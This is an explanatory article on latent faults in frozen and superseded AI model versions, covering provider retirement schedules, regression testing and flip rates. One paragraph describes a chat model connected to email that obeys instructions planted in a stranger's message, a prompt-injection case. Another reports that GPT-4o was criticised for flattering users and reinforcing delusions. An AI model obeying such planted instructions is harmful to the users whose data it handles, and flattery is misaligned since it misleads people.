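# Latent faults in frozen and superseded AI model versions

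## What is a latent fault in a frozen model version?

Training an AI language model adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. When training ends, the weights stop changing, and the result is a frozen version. People may use that version for years, and any defects in its weights remain. A latent fault is a defect in a released version that nobody has yet recognised and reported.

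A model's weights need a tokenizer to process text. The tokenizer cuts the text into tokens (words, fragments of words or single characters) from a fixed vocabulary, and the weights turn those tokens into a probability for every possible next token. The tokenizer has to stay the same because training fitted the weights to its vocabulary. The provider adds more software around the weights and tokenizer: a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's text), filters that block some requests or answers, a router that sends each request to a server, and sampling code that picks the next token. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) treats the trained model as one component of a larger system and recommends testing the component, the assembled system and the system in use.

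A provider usually freezes only the model's weights. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promises in *Model IDs and versioning* not to change the weights behind a model ID, but warns that the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change and occasionally shift behaviour slightly. With open weights, which the developer has published for download, users supply the surrounding software and the developer cannot recall the weights.

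### Names and states of a version

A snapshot is a name, often containing a date, that always refers to the same frozen version of a model. An alias is a name that the provider can point at a newer version without any action by the customer. OpenAI's *GPT-4o* page lists `gpt-4o` as an alias and `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` as a snapshot, which developers can use to keep behaviour consistent. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the alias `chat-latest` moved on 24 November 2026, and in 2025 Anthropic's *Models overview* said that aliases typically moved a week after a new snapshot was released.

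The format of a model name does not show whether the name is an alias or a snapshot. `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias, while `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a snapshot, because Anthropic dropped the dates from its model IDs with the 4.6 generation. A log that records only an alias is not enough to identify which weights produced a bad answer last year.

A version is superseded once its developer has released a replacement, whether or not the old one is still available. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, remains in service although Anthropic's *Models overview* now recommends Opus 5.5 for most work. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* rules out retiring Opus 4.6 before February 2027. A version is deprecated once the provider has announced an end date, as Anthropic did on 30 September 2026 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It is retired when the provider stops serving it, which happened to Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026,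 according to the November edition of *Model deprecations*. OpenAI calls retirement "shutdown". A version retired by one provider may still be available from another, since Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud set their own schedules for the Claude models they operate.

Neither company has a separate label for "superseded". Anthropic's "legacy" state is close, but no model in its November 2026 table has that status. The table lists Opus 4.6 as "active", the same as the newest release.

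### Fault, trigger, failure

The vocabulary for defects comes from dependability engineering, the study of when people can justifiably rely on a computer system. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define a failure as an event in which the service departs from correct service, an error as a wrong internal state that may reach the output, and a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. A fault is dormant until an input, called the trigger, activates it.

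A hypothetical model confuses micrograms with milligrams whenever a Portuguese text abbreviates the unit as "mcg". The fault is the defect in the weights, the trigger is a Portuguese prompt containing "mcg", and the failure is a dose a thousand times too large. Most users never send such a prompt.

The word "adjudged" matters here because a fault in a neural network is mostly inferred from a pattern of failures, whereas a programmer can often point to the faulty line of code. The trigger also does not always produce the failure. Sampling involves chance, so the same prompt may yield the right dose four times and the wrong one the fifth. Avižienis and colleagues call faults that engineers cannot activate systematically "elusive", and they put most of the development faults left in large and complex software in this class.

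The shortest definition of latency comes from *latent fault* (2024) in Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body: a "fault that has not become apparent". Latency is easily confused with dormancy, which concerns the fault's activity rather than what people know about it. The "mcg" fault could produce wrong doses every day and still be latent if the people who read them notice nothing.

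A failure that reveals a latent fault is what Electropedia's *manifestation* (2015) calls a manifestation. In ordinary software, a crash often reveals the fault. A fluent paragraph with one wrong number in it may not, because no error message accompanies it. A model can therefore fail long before anyone recognizes the fault. In the meantime, the failure can recur whenever its trigger does. Under the definition in Electropedia's *software failure* (2015), it recurs until someone removes the fault, which does not happen while the weights stay frozen.

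Sohn, Soremekun and Papadakis (2025), in *Latent Mutants*, describe latent faults as faults that enter a software project at one point in its history and come to light at another. They planted small artificial defects in 13 open-source Java projects and tracked the ones that the existing tests missed. Some of these later caused a test to fail, after about three and a half months on average, because the developers had either written a new test or changed the code in a way that exposed the defect. A frozen model's weights no longer change, but new tests, new users, unfamiliar kinds of input and changes in the surrounding software can still expose a fault.

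### Regressions, drift and serving errors

A latent fault may be why users complain that a model "has got worse" or "gets this wrong", but three other things can cause the same complaint.

A regression is a fault in a new version on something the old version got right. OpenAI acknowledged this risk in a 2023 blog post, which a user of its developer forum quotes in *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*. OpenAI wrote that most measures had improved but performance on some tasks might get worse, so customers could stay on a fixed version such as `gpt-4-0314`. Suppose the invented dosing model's successor handles "mcg" correctly but garbles fluid ounces. The error with ounces is a regression, while the error with "mcg" remains a fault in the old version. A regression test is not designed to find the "mcg" fault, because it checks whether the new version still does what the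 old one did correctly. The categories overlap when tests miss a regression, which then becomes a latent fault of the new version on the day of release.

Drift means that the world changes while the model does not. GPT-4o has a knowledge cutoff of 1 October 2023, and OpenAI plans to serve two of its snapshots until 14 January 2027. If a user asks one of them, without web search, who holds an office that changed hands in 2025, the answer will probably be out of date. The same answer was correct when the version came out, so there was no defect to overlook. Drift can also trigger a fault that was already in the model. If Portuguese hospitals adopted the abbreviation "mcg" only last year, the trigger became common then, but the fault has been in the weights from the start.

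A serving error is a fault in the software that runs a model, rather than in the model's weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such errors that affected Claude models in August and September of that year. One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third sometimes made the sampling code discard the most probable token.

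This last bug was in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. A workaround from December 2024 had accidentally hidden it until late August 2025, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. Serving software can thus have latent faults too, but they are much easier to remedy because engineers can roll back the software without changing the weights. Even so, Anthropic rolled back the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September but did not do so for Claude Opus 3, an older version that was by then deprecated, until 12 September, after user reports that fitted the same bug.

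Replaying the prompt several times on the weights as released, with serving software known to work, would distinguish most cases. If the bad answer disappears, the production software is the likely cause. If the answer persists but was correct on release day, the cause is drift. If it persists and was already wrong on release day, the fault is in the version itself, and it is also a regression if the predecessor answered the prompt correctly. Outside users can seldom do this test when the model runs only on the provider's machines.

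### The dates in a fault's life

A fault enters the model at some point in training. The exact day usually can't be determined, so the end of training serves as the latest possible date. The events that follow are the release, the first failure, the replacement of the version, the first recognition of the fault, public disclosure and a remedy. They don't always happen in that order, and some may never happen.

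Electropedia (2015) defines *fault detection* as the "event by which the presence of a fault becomes apparent", without specifying to whom. For the routing error of 2025, the detection date could differ by weeks depending on whose knowledge counts. Anthropic introduced the bug on 5 August. Users complained early that month, but they reported poor answers without recognising a fault, and Anthropic could not tell their complaints from the normal run of feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after introducing the bug, and published its account on 17 September, after 43 days.

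The gaps can be much wider over the life of a model version. The invented dosing model might have the following history, with every event on the first of the month. Training ends in January 2024, and the developer releases the version in April. In June a nurse gets a wrong dose, corrects it by hand and tells nobody. The successor appears in October 2024. In March 2026 a pharmacist sees the pattern and reports it to the developer. The developer discloses the fault in June 2026 and adds a filter against it in September.

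| Clock starts | Clock stops | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Release | First failure | 2 |
| Replacement | First report that recognises the fault | 17 |
| First failure | First report that recognises the fault | 21 |
| Release | First report that recognises the fault | 23 |
| End of training | First report that recognises the fault | 26 |
| Release | Disclosure | 26 |
| Release | Remedy | 29 |

Figures for one fault range from 2 to 29 months, and all are correct because they measure different periods. The 2-month figure is the time until the trigger appeared in use. The fault went unrecognised for 17 months after the developer had a newer model to maintain, and people were exposed to wrong doses for 21 months without anyone seeing the cause.

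Strictly defined, detection time runs from the first release of an affected version to the first report that recognises the fault, which is 23 months here. It rises to 35 months if an earlier version, released in April 2023, already had the same fault because the developer used the same training data. The end date is also uncertain, because the developer's staff may have known about the fault before the pharmacist wrote, and outsiders can only date the reports they can see.

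### Faults without a specification

All of this assumes that people can agree on what a fault is. Electropedia defines a software fault as a state that prevents the software "from performing as required", so a fault exists only relative to a requirement. In conventional software, according to Chandrasekaran and colleagues, a human turns requirements into decision logic. In a model, a learning algorithm derives that logic from data. For many inputs, such as a request for advice about a quarrel with a sister, testers have no oracle, meaning no reliable way to know the right output in advance.

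Some failures can be recognised without a specification, such as a dose that is wrong by a factor of a thousand or a Thai word in the middle of an English sentence. Others require human judgement, which may come late. Avižienis and colleagues allow for this in ordinary systems by judging failure against what the system is for, so a system can comply with its written specification and still fail. They concede that failures can be "subjective and disputable", and that people may recognise one only afterwards, from its consequences. They treat this as a complication, but it is probably closer to the normal case for language models, which take almost any text as input.

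A chat model from 2023 might follow any instruction in text that the user pastes in. While the model can only write replies, this looks like diligence. If a company connects the same version to its email in 2025, a stranger's message can contain instructions too, and the behaviour becomes a security hole even though the weights haven't changed. One can argue that the fault was there from the start as a vulnerability, which Avižienis and colleagues define as an internal fault that lets an external one do harm, or that there was no fault until somebody used the model where obeying strangers was dangerous. The detection time is about two years on the first reading and perhaps a few weeks on the second.

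No definition will settle every case, but an investigator can state which standard the behaviour broke and when that standard began to apply. If the output was already factually wrong or against the developer's own published rules on release day, the time from release to the first report is a real detection time. If the standard came later, most of that interval reflects how long people took to change their minds, so it does not belong in the same average as real detection times.

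## Why do replaced versions stay in use?

A latent fault can do harm only while people still run the version that contains it. When the model runs on the provider's servers, the provider decides when to retire the version, and some customers keep using it until then. People who have downloaded the weights can run them for as long as they like.

### Reasons for staying on an old version

Many applications name a snapshot in their code to keep their outputs consistent. Moving to a new version then takes work, because the prompts and the software that reads the answers may depend on the old one's quirks. The newer model may also reject requests that the older one accepted. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces Google announcements, lists several such changes between Gemini 2.5 Pro and its replacement, Gemini 3.8 Flash. For example, Google replaced the setting that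 controls how much the model reasons and removed the sampling settings.

OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both the old and new models and compare outputs, response times and costs before they switch. A company whose application already works gains little from doing this early, so it may well wait until the provider sets an end date for the old model.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a customer's own examples, makes an old version harder to replace. The fine-tuned model has its own weights, derived from those of a base model, so the customer has to train again to get the same adjustments on a newer base. OpenAI is ending fine-tuning on its self-service platform. It stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers on 7 May 2026 and will stop accepting training jobs from the remaining ones after 6 January 2027. They can keep using their existing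 fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the base. A fine-tuned model probably inherits many of its base's faults, and often only one company uses the model and could notice them.

Models with open weights have no end date. Google launched one, Gemma 4, in April 2026. Google can stop serving it through its own API (the interface through which other companies' software sends requests), but downloaded copies will keep working.

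Google cannot measure how much people use those copies. Download counts from a hosting site are a poor guide to how many people still rely on an old model. An automated test that downloads the same file every night adds 365 downloads a year for a single user, while a hospital that downloads the file once and serves a thousand employees for three years adds one.

Regulation may also keep an old version in place. Suppose a regulator has approved prescribing software that contains the hypothetical dosing model from the previous section, based on tests of those exact weights. The manufacturer cannot assume the results hold for a successor, so it has to repeat the tests and, where the rules require it, apply for approval again. This follows from how such approvals work, but it is unclear how many approved products run on superseded language models.

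A related problem is that the successor sometimes does not meet a customer's requirements. In the forum post *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, the developer of a family wellness application says that its data processing must remain in Canada. The recommended replacements appeared to be available only in global, US and EU locations. In *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models for gemini-2.5-flash and gemini-2.5-pro*, another customer who ran both models in production found only preview versions to move to. These two posts do not establish how common the problem is.

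Some people prefer the old version. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, and restored it for paying subscribers after they protested. Some had grown attached to the model, which The Decoder describes as known for a people-pleasing style. According to VentureBeat, a critic named Terre thought GPT-4o was prone to flattery and to reinforcing delusions. He saw the campaign to preserve it as evidence of the problem, because the model pleased people so well that they resisted its retirement. If he was right, a fault can keep a version in use longer, though this fault was no longer latent because people were arguing about it in public.

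### OpenAI's retirements in 2026

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on its second attempt. On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as generating creative ideas, and because they preferred the model's warmth. Most use had since shifted to GPT-5.2, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

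That small share amounts to 100,000 people for every 100 million users. It probably understates how popular GPT-4o was among those who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers. The figure also covers only ChatGPT. The notice left the API unchanged, so applications built on GPT-4o continued to work, and OpenAI has published no comparable figure for them.

OpenAI keeps some versions available through its API for about a year after removing them from ChatGPT. It is due to retire the last GPT-4o snapshots on 14 January 2027, eleven months after it removed the model from ChatGPT. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and plans to serve it through the API until 1 April 2027.

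A large group of older models had an earlier end date, 23 October 2026. The August 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 17 entries for that day, 12 in the main table and five in a separate table of fine-tuned versions. They include `gpt-4-0613`, a GPT-4 snapshot from June 2023, and the first GPT-4o snapshot, from May 2024. One entry, `gpt-4-1106-preview`, also appears among the models that OpenAI had already shut down in March, so the true number may be 16.

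By November, the whole group had disappeared from OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns. This is consistent with the models being shut down on schedule but doesn't prove it, because the November edition doesn't list past shutdowns.

### How long versions remain in service

If the October shutdown went ahead as planned, `gpt-4-0613` was in service for 40 months. For latent faults, the time a version stays in service after its successor's release also matters. The table gives both periods for six versions whose direct successor has a clear release date. The months are calculated from dates published by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Google Cloud, Google's platform for business customers.

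| Version | Start | Successor | End | Months in service | Months after successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4-0314` | 14 Mar 2023 | 13 Jun 2023 | 26 Mar 2026 | 36 | 33 |
| `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | 6 Aug 2024 | 20 Nov 2024 | 14 Jan 2027 (planned) | 29 | 26 |
| `gpt-5-2025-08-07` | 7 Aug 2025 | 13 Nov 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 (planned) | 16 | 13 |
| `claude-3-5-sonnet-20240620` | 20 Jun 2024 | 22 Oct 2024 | 28 Oct 2025 | 16 | 12 |
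| `gemini-2.0-flash` | 5 Feb 2025 | 17 Jun 2025 | 1 Jun 2026 | 16 | 11 |
| `gemini-1.5-pro-001` | 24 May 2024 | 24 Sep 2024 | 24 May 2025 | 12 | 8 |

All six versions spend at least two thirds of their service life superseded, and `gpt-4-0314` spent more than nine tenths. Six versions are not a representative sample, but the pattern is unsurprising when a developer releases a successor within months and customers need a year or more to switch.

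The start dates for OpenAI and Anthropic come from the model names and can be off by some days. For instance, the name of Claude Haiku 4.5 includes the date 1 October 2025, but the model was probably released around 15 October, because Anthropic promised to keep it until at least 15 October 2026 and normally sets that earliest date a year after release.

Service lives seem to be getting shorter. The two GPT-4 snapshots lasted at least three years, whereas GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are due to last 16 and 17 months. Claude Opus 4.1 was available from Anthropic for exactly a year. In the most extreme case, Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and replaced it 56 days later, on 8 October. If a fault in a hosted version takes two years to surface, the version may be gone before anyone recognises the fault. The successor may contain the same fault, but nobody outside the company could then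 check whether the old version had it.

### Notice periods and what happens at the end

The three companies differ in how much warning they give and in what happens to requests that still name the old version.

| Provider | Stated minimum notice | Recent case | Requests after the end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models, 3 for specialised variants and image models; as little as 2 weeks for previews | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1: 3 months | Standard API rejects them |
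| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 61 days | They fail with an error |
| Google (Gemini API) | No fixed period | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 29 days | Google sends them to a newer model |

OpenAI can shorten its six-month notice period when safety or compliance requires it. It announced the end of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 October 2026, three months ahead, and gave no reason for the shorter notice. OpenAI may also arrange dedicated capacity for a customer who wants to keep a model after its end date, so a faulty version can stay in use when most people can no longer test it.

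Anthropic used to give more warning before retiring a model. In 2025, users of Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 had six months' notice. That year, Anthropic described 60 days' notice as a special arrangement for the Claude 1 models because few people used them. Sixty days is now the minimum for every public model, and the four rounds of retirements that Anthropic announced between April and November 2026 each came with 60 to 62 days' notice. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new releases, and concedes that researchers lose access to versions they want to compare.

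Google's dates are less firm. In June 2026, Google's *Gemini deprecations* gave only the earliest possible shutdown dates and promised unspecified "advance notice" of the exact ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how far such a date can move:

- Customers first planned for 17 June 2026.
- By June, Google was listing 16 October as the earliest end date.
- On 18 September, Google announced that the 2.5 models were not deprecated and would remain available until further notice, though only to people who had already used them.
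- On 2 November it deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro after all, with effect from 1 December.

Retirement dates can also differ between Google's own platforms. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer asked about finding 20 October 2026 on one platform and no end date on the other. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* record an extension for the image version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, from October 2026 to March 2027. Extensions like this give customers some reason to wait.

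Since 1 December, Google has sent requests for `gemini-2.5-pro` to Gemini 3.8 Flash, in effect turning the name of a frozen version into an alias. The customer's application keeps running, but it exchanges the old version's faults for the new one's, possibly without the customer noticing. With OpenAI and Anthropic, the application stops working on the version's end date, which at least forces someone to choose a replacement.

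### What changes once a version has a successor

After a developer releases a successor, most users leave the old version, and the developer's staff turn to the new one and write new tests with it in mind. Some of these changes are better documented than others.

The evidence is strongest for the fall in use. The 0.1% figure for ChatGPT supports it, and OpenAI also described the older models it scheduled for retirement in September 2025, including `gpt-4-0314`, as having "declining usage". Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the number of API requests per version, so it is unclear how steep the decline is or how soon after a replacement it begins.

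The shift of staff away from old models is partly an inference. OpenAI wrote in January 2026 that retiring models lets it focus on improving the ones most people use, which implies that keeping the old ones takes some effort. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* argues that each additional model adds to the work of support, evaluation and safety monitoring. That is a trade journalist's reasoning, and a company that keeps an old model may well continue to do all of that work.

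Both OpenAI and Anthropic have defined a "legacy" model as one that no longer receives updates. Since the weights are frozen anyway, this definition leaves open whether anyone still investigates reports about the model. Anthropic fixed the 2025 serving error for Claude Opus 3 eight days later than for Claude Haiku 3.5. The delay could reflect a lack of attention to older models, but this is only one case, and engineers may have had no sign of trouble with Opus 3 until users reported it.

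The claim that developers write new tests mainly for the successor is an inference from their incentives. A test result can still change whether they release the new model, but they have already released the old one. None of the three companies has disclosed how often it runs new tests on superseded versions that it still serves.

Some old versions also stop gaining users. Google's announcement of 18 September closed the 2.5 models to new users, and Google Cloud blocks new access to a model one month before its retirement. The remaining users are mostly established customers whose applications send similar requests every day. They are probably less likely than new users to send a trigger that no one has tried, and lower traffic also gives a rare trigger fewer chances to occur. Existing customers can still connect an old version to a new tool, as in the email example, so it still receives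 some unfamiliar input.

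## Why does testing a new release leave the old one untested?

Before replacing a model version, developers usually test the new version against the old one. Since both process the same inputs, the comparison could also reveal faults in the old version. But the developers are deciding whether to release the new version, and they use the old one as the standard.

### The steps of a regression test

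For a language model, a regression test has four steps:

1. The developers assemble a fixed set of test items, often with the correct answers.
2. They run the old version on every item and store its outputs as the baseline.
3. They run the new version on the same items.
4. They compare the outputs item by item and decide whether the new version is good enough to release.

Suppose the test set for the hypothetical dosing model contains a Portuguese prescription with "mcg", which the old version misreads as milligrams. If the set has no correct answers, testers can only compare the new version's outputs with the old version's stored outputs. A new version with the same fault passes because it gives the same wrong dose, while one that gives the right dose differs from the stored output, which a hurried tester might even record as a regression. *GenAIOps for GenAI Model-Agility* (2025) describes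 this kind of test, in which the application should return the same answer before and after a change of model.

If the set does include correct answers, the old version's error is visible in the data, but the comparison may still leave it out. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) presents a tool for testing successive versions of text classifiers, models that assign texts labels such as "positive" or "negative". The tool compares two versions only on the items that both classify correctly, to separate changes in behaviour from ordinary mistakes. This is sensible for judging the new version, but it excludes every item that the old version got wrong. Once developers accept the new version, its outputs become the baseline for the next comparison.

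### Negative and positive flips

The usual way to count the differences comes from image recognition. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call an item a negative flip if the old model got it right and the new one gets it wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. The negative flip rate measures regression:

negative flip rate = number of negative flips ÷ number of test items

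Suppose that the old version answers 900 of 1,000 items correctly and the new one 930, with 20 negative flips and 50 positive ones.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 880 | 20 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The negative flip rate is 2%. Some researchers instead divide the 20 negative flips by the 900 items that the old version got right, which gives 2.2%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) uses this definition, so its rates are not directly comparable with those of Yan and colleagues.

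The developers will look into the 20 negative flips, because these could stop the release. *AgentDevel* (2026) applies release engineering to AI agents. It treats flips from pass to fail as regressions and flips from fail to pass as fixes, and uses both to decide whether to promote or discard a release candidate. Neither decision requires anyone to do anything about the old version.

The 50 positive flips count in favour of the new version, but they also identify 50 inputs on which the old version gives wrong answers to the people still using it. Because the new version agrees with the answer key on these inputs, the key is less likely to be wrong. The 50 errors may not all be separate faults, since confusion about one unit could cause a dozen of them.

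These faults are latent even though the developers knew when they released the old version that it got 100 items wrong. They knew only its score, and nobody could tell from 900 out of 1,000 that the errors included a pattern involving Portuguese abbreviations.

The other 50 items, which both versions get wrong, are even less likely to attract attention. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that comparing implementations reveals a fault only if at least one of them produces a different output. A fault that the successor inherited therefore produces no flip.

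### How many flips updates produce

Flips are common even when accuracy barely changes. Yan and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice, changing only the random starting values of the weights. Both models were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images.

Xie, Lai and colleagues found the same in language processing (*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, 2021). They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on seven tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same. When they repeated the training with another random seed, average accuracy fell from 84.6% to 84.1%, and 4.3% of the items were negative flips. Because the change in accuracy equals positive flips minus negative flips, about 3.8% of the items must have been positive flips, which exposed errors in the first model even though the second was slightly worse overall.

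In a study of newer models, Sheng and Lu compared five pairs of successive open-weight releases, each model with seven to nine billion weights. On 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, Qwen3 was 2.1 percentage points more accurate than Qwen2.5, but it got 365 of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly wrong. The gain in accuracy implies about 430 positive flips, questions that Qwen2.5 got wrong and Qwen3 got right, so a routine comparison of the two models documents hundreds of errors in the older one. On grade-school maths problems, where both models did well, Qwen3 failed only 31 of the 1,196 that Qwen2.5 had solved. These models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, for which the numbers may differ.

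Researchers have mostly tried to reduce negative flips. Yan and colleagues trained a new image classifier to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the images the old one got right. This cut the negative flip rate from 6.4% to 2.4% with almost no change in accuracy. They warn that imitation without this extra weight can also reduce positive flips, which means the new model may repeat the old one's mistakes.

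Sheng and Lu tried a different remedy by sending the old model the 10% of inputs with the highest estimated risk of a negative flip. In three trials, accuracy changed by −0.3, 0 and +1.8 percentage points. The gains were small because the old model correctly answered some inputs that the new one got wrong, but also repeated errors that the new one had corrected.

### Old faults in the baseline

Alteron, published in July 2026, uses metamorphic testing, which means changing an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output and checking whether that effect occurs. For example, adding extra spaces to a sentence should leave its label unchanged. The tool measures how much the share of passed checks changes from one version to the next.

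Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of a BERT-type classifier. They produced the second by retraining, the third by distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) and the fourth by storing the weights at lower precision. They evaluated each of the three updates with nine combinations of data and checks, which produced 27 reports. The reports contained 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release.

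In one case, retraining raised accuracy on a test of logical inference from 46% to 73%. But on the 7,513 items both versions classified correctly, the share that passed the extra-spaces check fell from 69% to 45%. Measuring accuracy alone would have missed this regression, which is a good reason to use the tool.

The old version itself failed the check on 31% of these items, which means that added spaces changed its label for about 2,300 sentences. Alteron stores these failures in the baseline but does not flag them, because it flags only a large enough decline between versions. If the new version had also failed on 31%, the report would have shown no regression. The comparison also left out the items that the old version misclassified without the added spaces, which were more than half of the total.

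New faults can enter the baseline too. Five of the 16 flagged regressions did not block a release under the settings used. If developers accept a version despite such a warning, its weaker behaviour becomes the baseline for the next version.

### Random outputs

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a difference between two outputs may be due to chance. *GenAIOps for GenAI Model-Agility* asks whether traditional regression testing is appropriate under these conditions. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, argued that regression testing needs fundamental changes because outputs vary randomly, small changes in a prompt can alter the result, and correctness means something different for language models.

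Developers can remove much of the randomness by always choosing the most probable token, as Sheng and Lu did. That makes the test repeatable, but most applications don't run this way, and the test may miss faults that appear only in some answers. If the dosing model normally gives the wrong dose in one answer out of five, it may well give the correct dose every time in this test.

Another reply is to ask each question several times and compare how often each version answers correctly. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) gave 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions to two pairs of successive models, ten times each. For every question, Cacioli divided the change in the share of correct answers by an estimate of its random error, and counted the change as reliable if the result was above 1.96 or below −1.96. This method comes from clinical psychology, where it helps clinicians judge whether a patient has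 really improved.

Accuracy rose by only 1.6 percentage points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, but performance reliably improved on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worsened on 10.3%. Comparing one answer from each version missed 42% of these reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it did find were not reliable.

These percentages depend on Cacioli's threshold for a reliable change, which was probably too low. For the Llama pair, a difference of two correct answers out of ten counted as reliable. If both versions answer a question correctly half the time, two sets of ten answers will differ by at least two about 50% of the time by chance. Cacioli concedes that using one error estimate for all questions is an approximation. Still, 71% of the reliable changes were at least four answers out of ten, which is much harder to explain by chance.

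Repeated sampling also helps find the old version's own faults. If a fault appears in one answer in five, sampling ten answers instead of one cuts the chance of missing it from 80% to about 11%.

Developers can also test properties that must hold however the model words its answer. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) recommends a frozen set of tests that runs whenever the model, the prompts or the underlying documents change. The tests are meant to detect breaches of constraints, such as a new factual error or a weakened refusal, rather than enforce identical text. When testers who deliberately attack the system find a weakness, they add it to the set.

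Property tests are particularly useful for old versions because they don't need another version for comparison. For example, the dosing model must give the same dose whether a prescription is written in English or Portuguese. A tester could have checked this in 2024 without knowing the correct dose, and the check would have exposed the "mcg" fault. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a model that makes the same error in both languages also passes. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that a system that satisfies every tested relation may still have bugs.

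### Faults in the test software

The harness, the software that runs a test and scores the outputs, can also have faults. Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026) report in *One Verdict Is Not Enough* that they found a fault in their own harness while developing TetraState, a testing method they published in October 2026.

TetraState tests models that predict how a scene in a video will continue. Each of its 506 tests pairs a physically possible video with an impossible one, such as a solid object passing through a barrier, and the model has to identify the possible one. Every test runs under four settings that differ in how much of the video the model receives at once. A test is a consistent pass if the model passes it under all four settings, and a consistent fail if the model fails it under all four.

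The harness for V-JEPA 2, a video model made by Meta, wrongly included empty entries, which had a value of zero, when it averaged the scores. The harness never crashed, and its scores looked normal. Huo and colleagues found the fault by reading the code. Correcting it raised accuracy only from 48.3% to 48.5%, but 11 tests changed category, eight of them between consistent pass and consistent fail.

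A second, intentional change to the scoring raised accuracy by 2.6 points and changed the category of 214 tests, although the model's weights stayed the same. The model judged 226 tests correctly, down from 228. Accuracy still rose because more tests ended in a two-two tie, and ties are left out of the accuracy calculation.

Stored outputs and scores are therefore not a permanent record of what a frozen version does. If developers correct the harness after a release, they need to rescore the old version, and possibly rerun it, before comparing it fairly with a new one. Huo and colleagues recommend treating the harness as part of the system under test and giving each revision its own identifier. Their two examples come from one model, and they devised the comparison after seeing the results, so it is unclear how often such faults occur elsewhere.

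### Tests written after the replacement

A regression test at least runs the old version once. The bigger gap is in tests that developers write later. They probably run these mostly on newer versions, with at most the direct predecessor for comparison.

Developers keep writing new tests. OpenAI wrote in its system card for GPT-5, the safety report published at launch, that recent models scored nearly perfectly on its standard test for disallowed content. It therefore created a new test and planned to stop publishing results for the old one. The 2024 snapshots of GPT-4o had all come out before then, and a good result on the old test does not show how they would have done on the new one.

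System cards cover a model's safety at launch. According to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*, OpenAI set up a public results page that it intended to update afterwards. The page shows only some of OpenAI's safety results, so a missing result doesn't prove that OpenAI never ran the test.

New tests can change what people believe about old models. METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, introduced a larger set of tasks in January 2026 and ran it on some older models too. METR (2026) reports that its estimates for older models fell. As a result, its estimate of how long this measure takes to double, based on models since 2023, fell from 165 to 131 days. METR evaluated fewer models with the new set than with the old one, and it warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that limited capacity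 may lead it to measure new releases late or skip them. METR measures ability rather than faults, but anyone who runs new tests on old versions faces the same limits on capacity.

The delay can be long. If the developer of the dosing model wrote a test of Portuguese prescriptions in January 2025, three months after releasing the successor, also running it on the old version would have revealed the "mcg" fault 14 months before the pharmacist reported it.

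### Running new tests on every version still served

The remedy is to run each new test on every version that people can still use. Linux developers already do something similar. They maintain older "stable" versions of the kernel, the core of the operating system, alongside the newest one. *Linux Kernel Selftests*, part of the kernel documentation, explains that several groups run the newest tests on stable releases, because a test written for a newly found bug should also be able to run on an older kernel. It therefore calls for developers to keep test code compatible with older kernels.

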